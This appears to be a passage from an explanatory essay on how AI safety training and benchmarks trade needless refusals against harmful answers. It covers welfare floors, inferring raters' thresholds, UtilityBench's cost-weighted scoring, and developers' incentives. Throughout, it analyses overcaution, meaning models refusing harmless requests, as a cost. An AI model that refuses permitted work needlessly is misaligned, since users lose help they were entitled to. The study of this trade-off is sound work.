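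These figures are weaker evidence about false alarms than they appear. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious requests, where a flat refusal was not a false alarm. The gain on harmless requests was small. The method seems to have improved justified refusals more than it reduced needless ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims directly at improving justified refusals. It keeps the model's decision to refuse and adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

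### Floors under people's losses

A policy with good average results can still hurt a few people badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, which likens pooled RLHF to a lottery among labelers, also proposes a way to limit individual losses:

$$\text{maximize } \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge b_n \text{ for every person } n.$$

Here $U_n$ is person $n$'s expected welfare relative to what it would be if the model chose between outputs at random, $w_n$ is that person's weight and $b_n$ is their floor. With a floor of zero, nobody may do worse than they would under random choices. The solution amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor.

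The researchers calculated the effect for 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, using preferences estimated from each annotator's choices, and did not retrain a chatbot. Without floors, some annotators did worse than under random choices, whether the system maximized total welfare, used ordinary RLHF or followed the lottery. Floors prevented losses beyond the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people whose floors were hard to meet accounted for this reduction.

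Floors work best when people can offset losses on some questions with gains on others. If the phone question were the only one, a floor of zero for everyone would force the model to answer exactly half the time. Answering more often would hurt phone owners, and answering less often would hurt the users who mostly feel false alarms. In the earlier example, those users value an answer over a refusal by 0.43, so each of them would lose about 0.22 if the model refused every time instead of half the time. The model could always refuse only if their floor were at least that far below zero.

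More seriously, the method protects only people whose preferences it can estimate. In this dataset, that meant annotators with at least 20 responses. A phone owner who has never compared two answers has no estimated preferences, so the calculation cannot limit that owner's loss. The developer could invent preferences for absent owners, but would then be deciding how much those owners' privacy matters.

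### Working back from a rater's threshold

Another option is to measure a rater's bias and remove it from the labels. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study inverse decision theory, which uses a person's decisions to infer the costs they count. They prove that the payoffs for all four combinations of decision and fact reduce to one number, which equals the person's decision threshold. To estimate this threshold, the developer orders cases by probability of harm and looks for the point where the person's decisions switch.

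Obvious cases reveal nothing, because people with very different priorities would all block a request that is certain to be harmful. The number of decisions needed is at most about

$$m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error in the threshold, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of a larger error, and $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If harm probabilities run evenly from 0 to 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 74 decisions are enough to come within 0.05 of the threshold with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740.

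Take the rater who mostly feels false alarms, with $F = 1$, $M = 9$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. A developer who knows $F$ and $M$ could correct this rater's labels as follows:

1. From the rater's decisions, find that the threshold is 0.53, which is odds of 10 to 9.
2. Divide by the correct odds, $F/M = 1/9$, to find that $a/b = 10$.
3. Move the threshold to 0.10 and relabel the requests between 0.10 and 0.53 as ones to block.

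The correction fails if the developer knows neither the true costs nor the cost shares. The developer can infer only the product $(a/b)(F/M)$ from the decisions, and many combinations of costs and shares give the same product.

| How the rater counts costs | $a/b$ | True cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Correct threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the cost of a miss, all of a false alarm | 10 | 9 | 0.10 |
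| A third of the cost of a miss, all of a false alarm | 3 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Both costs in full | 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

These three raters would make the same decision on every request, so more labels would not tell them apart. Knowing the true costs solves the problem, but a developer who knows them and the probability of harm can set the threshold without asking a rater. The method is more useful when the developer knows the shares and wants to learn the costs.

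An extension of the method might reveal the shares. Laidlaw and Russell show how to estimate separate thresholds for different groups of cases, for example to check whether a doctor treats insured and uninsured patients alike. A developer could compare a rater's decisions when the rater's own phone is at risk with their decisions when a stranger's is. If the thresholds were 0.10 and 0.53, their odds would differ by a factor of ten. A rater who thought both owners would suffer equally would be giving the stranger's loss a tenth as much weight as their own.

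This assumes that the rater minimizes expected losses and that the developer knows how likely harm was, given what the rater saw. People who judged dots for unequal payoffs moved their thresholds much less than they should have. A developer using the method would wrongly conclude that these people considered the two errors almost equally bad. Laidlaw and Russell allow for people who ignore some of the evidence, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but the developer needs to observe more decisions if they don't know what the person ignored.

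### Tests that price each error

Developers choose between finished models partly by their test scores, so a test that counts every error equally can undo a careful balance in training. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each wrong answer its own cost. Their test has 15,000 questions. Half have a definite answer, and a model should decline the other half, for example because information is missing. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and a needless refusal loses $C_R$ points. On an answerable question, a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

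$$\frac{L - C_R}{1 + L}.$$

Lei and colleagues set $C_R$, the cost of a needless refusal, to 2. To answer, a model then needs a confidence of 70 percent if a wrong answer costs 9, and 97 percent at the test's highest cost, about 105. When a wrong answer costs less than 2, as it does for about half of the questions, the formula favours answering even if the answer is certain to be wrong, because a needless refusal costs more.

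To set the costs, language models compared questions four at a time and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most damage to someone who relied on it and the one where it would do the least. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on the choices of 25 graduate students.

The costs changed which models looked best. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 percent of the answerable questions, compared with 62 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 62 percent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 92 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it scored lower overall (0.73 against 0.82, where 1 is the best possible). The ranking of the 20 models barely changed for values of $C_R$ between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially at 16 and above.

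UtilityBench penalizes mistakes but not the misuse of correct answers. Accurate instructions for getting into someone else's phone would earn a point, however much they hurt the owner. To cover harm that users do to third parties, a test would also need to penalize correct answers to dangerous requests.

### Developers bear only some of the costs too

Someone still has to choose the limit in Safe RLHF, write OpenAI's policies, set the floors and decide how heavily a test penalizes a refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* assumes that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on a policy, and treats designing one as outside its scope.

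A developer's own stakes can distort these choices. Needless refusals drive customers away, and a widely reported misuse can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, but the company loses nothing when a phone owner never learns how the snoop got in. If a company counts the full cost of false alarms but only a third of the cost of misses, its threshold in the running example is 0.25 instead of 0.10. With a written policy, the company would then apply that threshold to every request, without the disagreement among raters that might have exposed the problem. None of these studies measured developers' cost shares, so it is unclear whether developers would usually choose better than their raters.

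This objection isn't a reason to leave the trade-off in the ratings, because the developer already influences it there by choosing the raters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* acknowledges that floors and weights concentrate power in whoever sets them, and leaves open who that should be. It argues that stating the floors and weights openly at least lets other people contest them. Phone owners can object to a published policy that values their privacy too little, but they can't easily find the same judgment in a million thumbs-up ratings.

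As with raters, only the ratio between a developer's shares of the two costs matters. If a company loses a tenth of what needless refusals cost its users, making it liable for a tenth of the harm from misses would give it a reason to choose the right threshold. That would require courts or regulators to trace at least some of the harm back to the chatbot.

Evaluators can avoid imposing a single ratio by publishing both error rates, as OpenAI did for its rules. Readers can then weigh the two errors for themselves.
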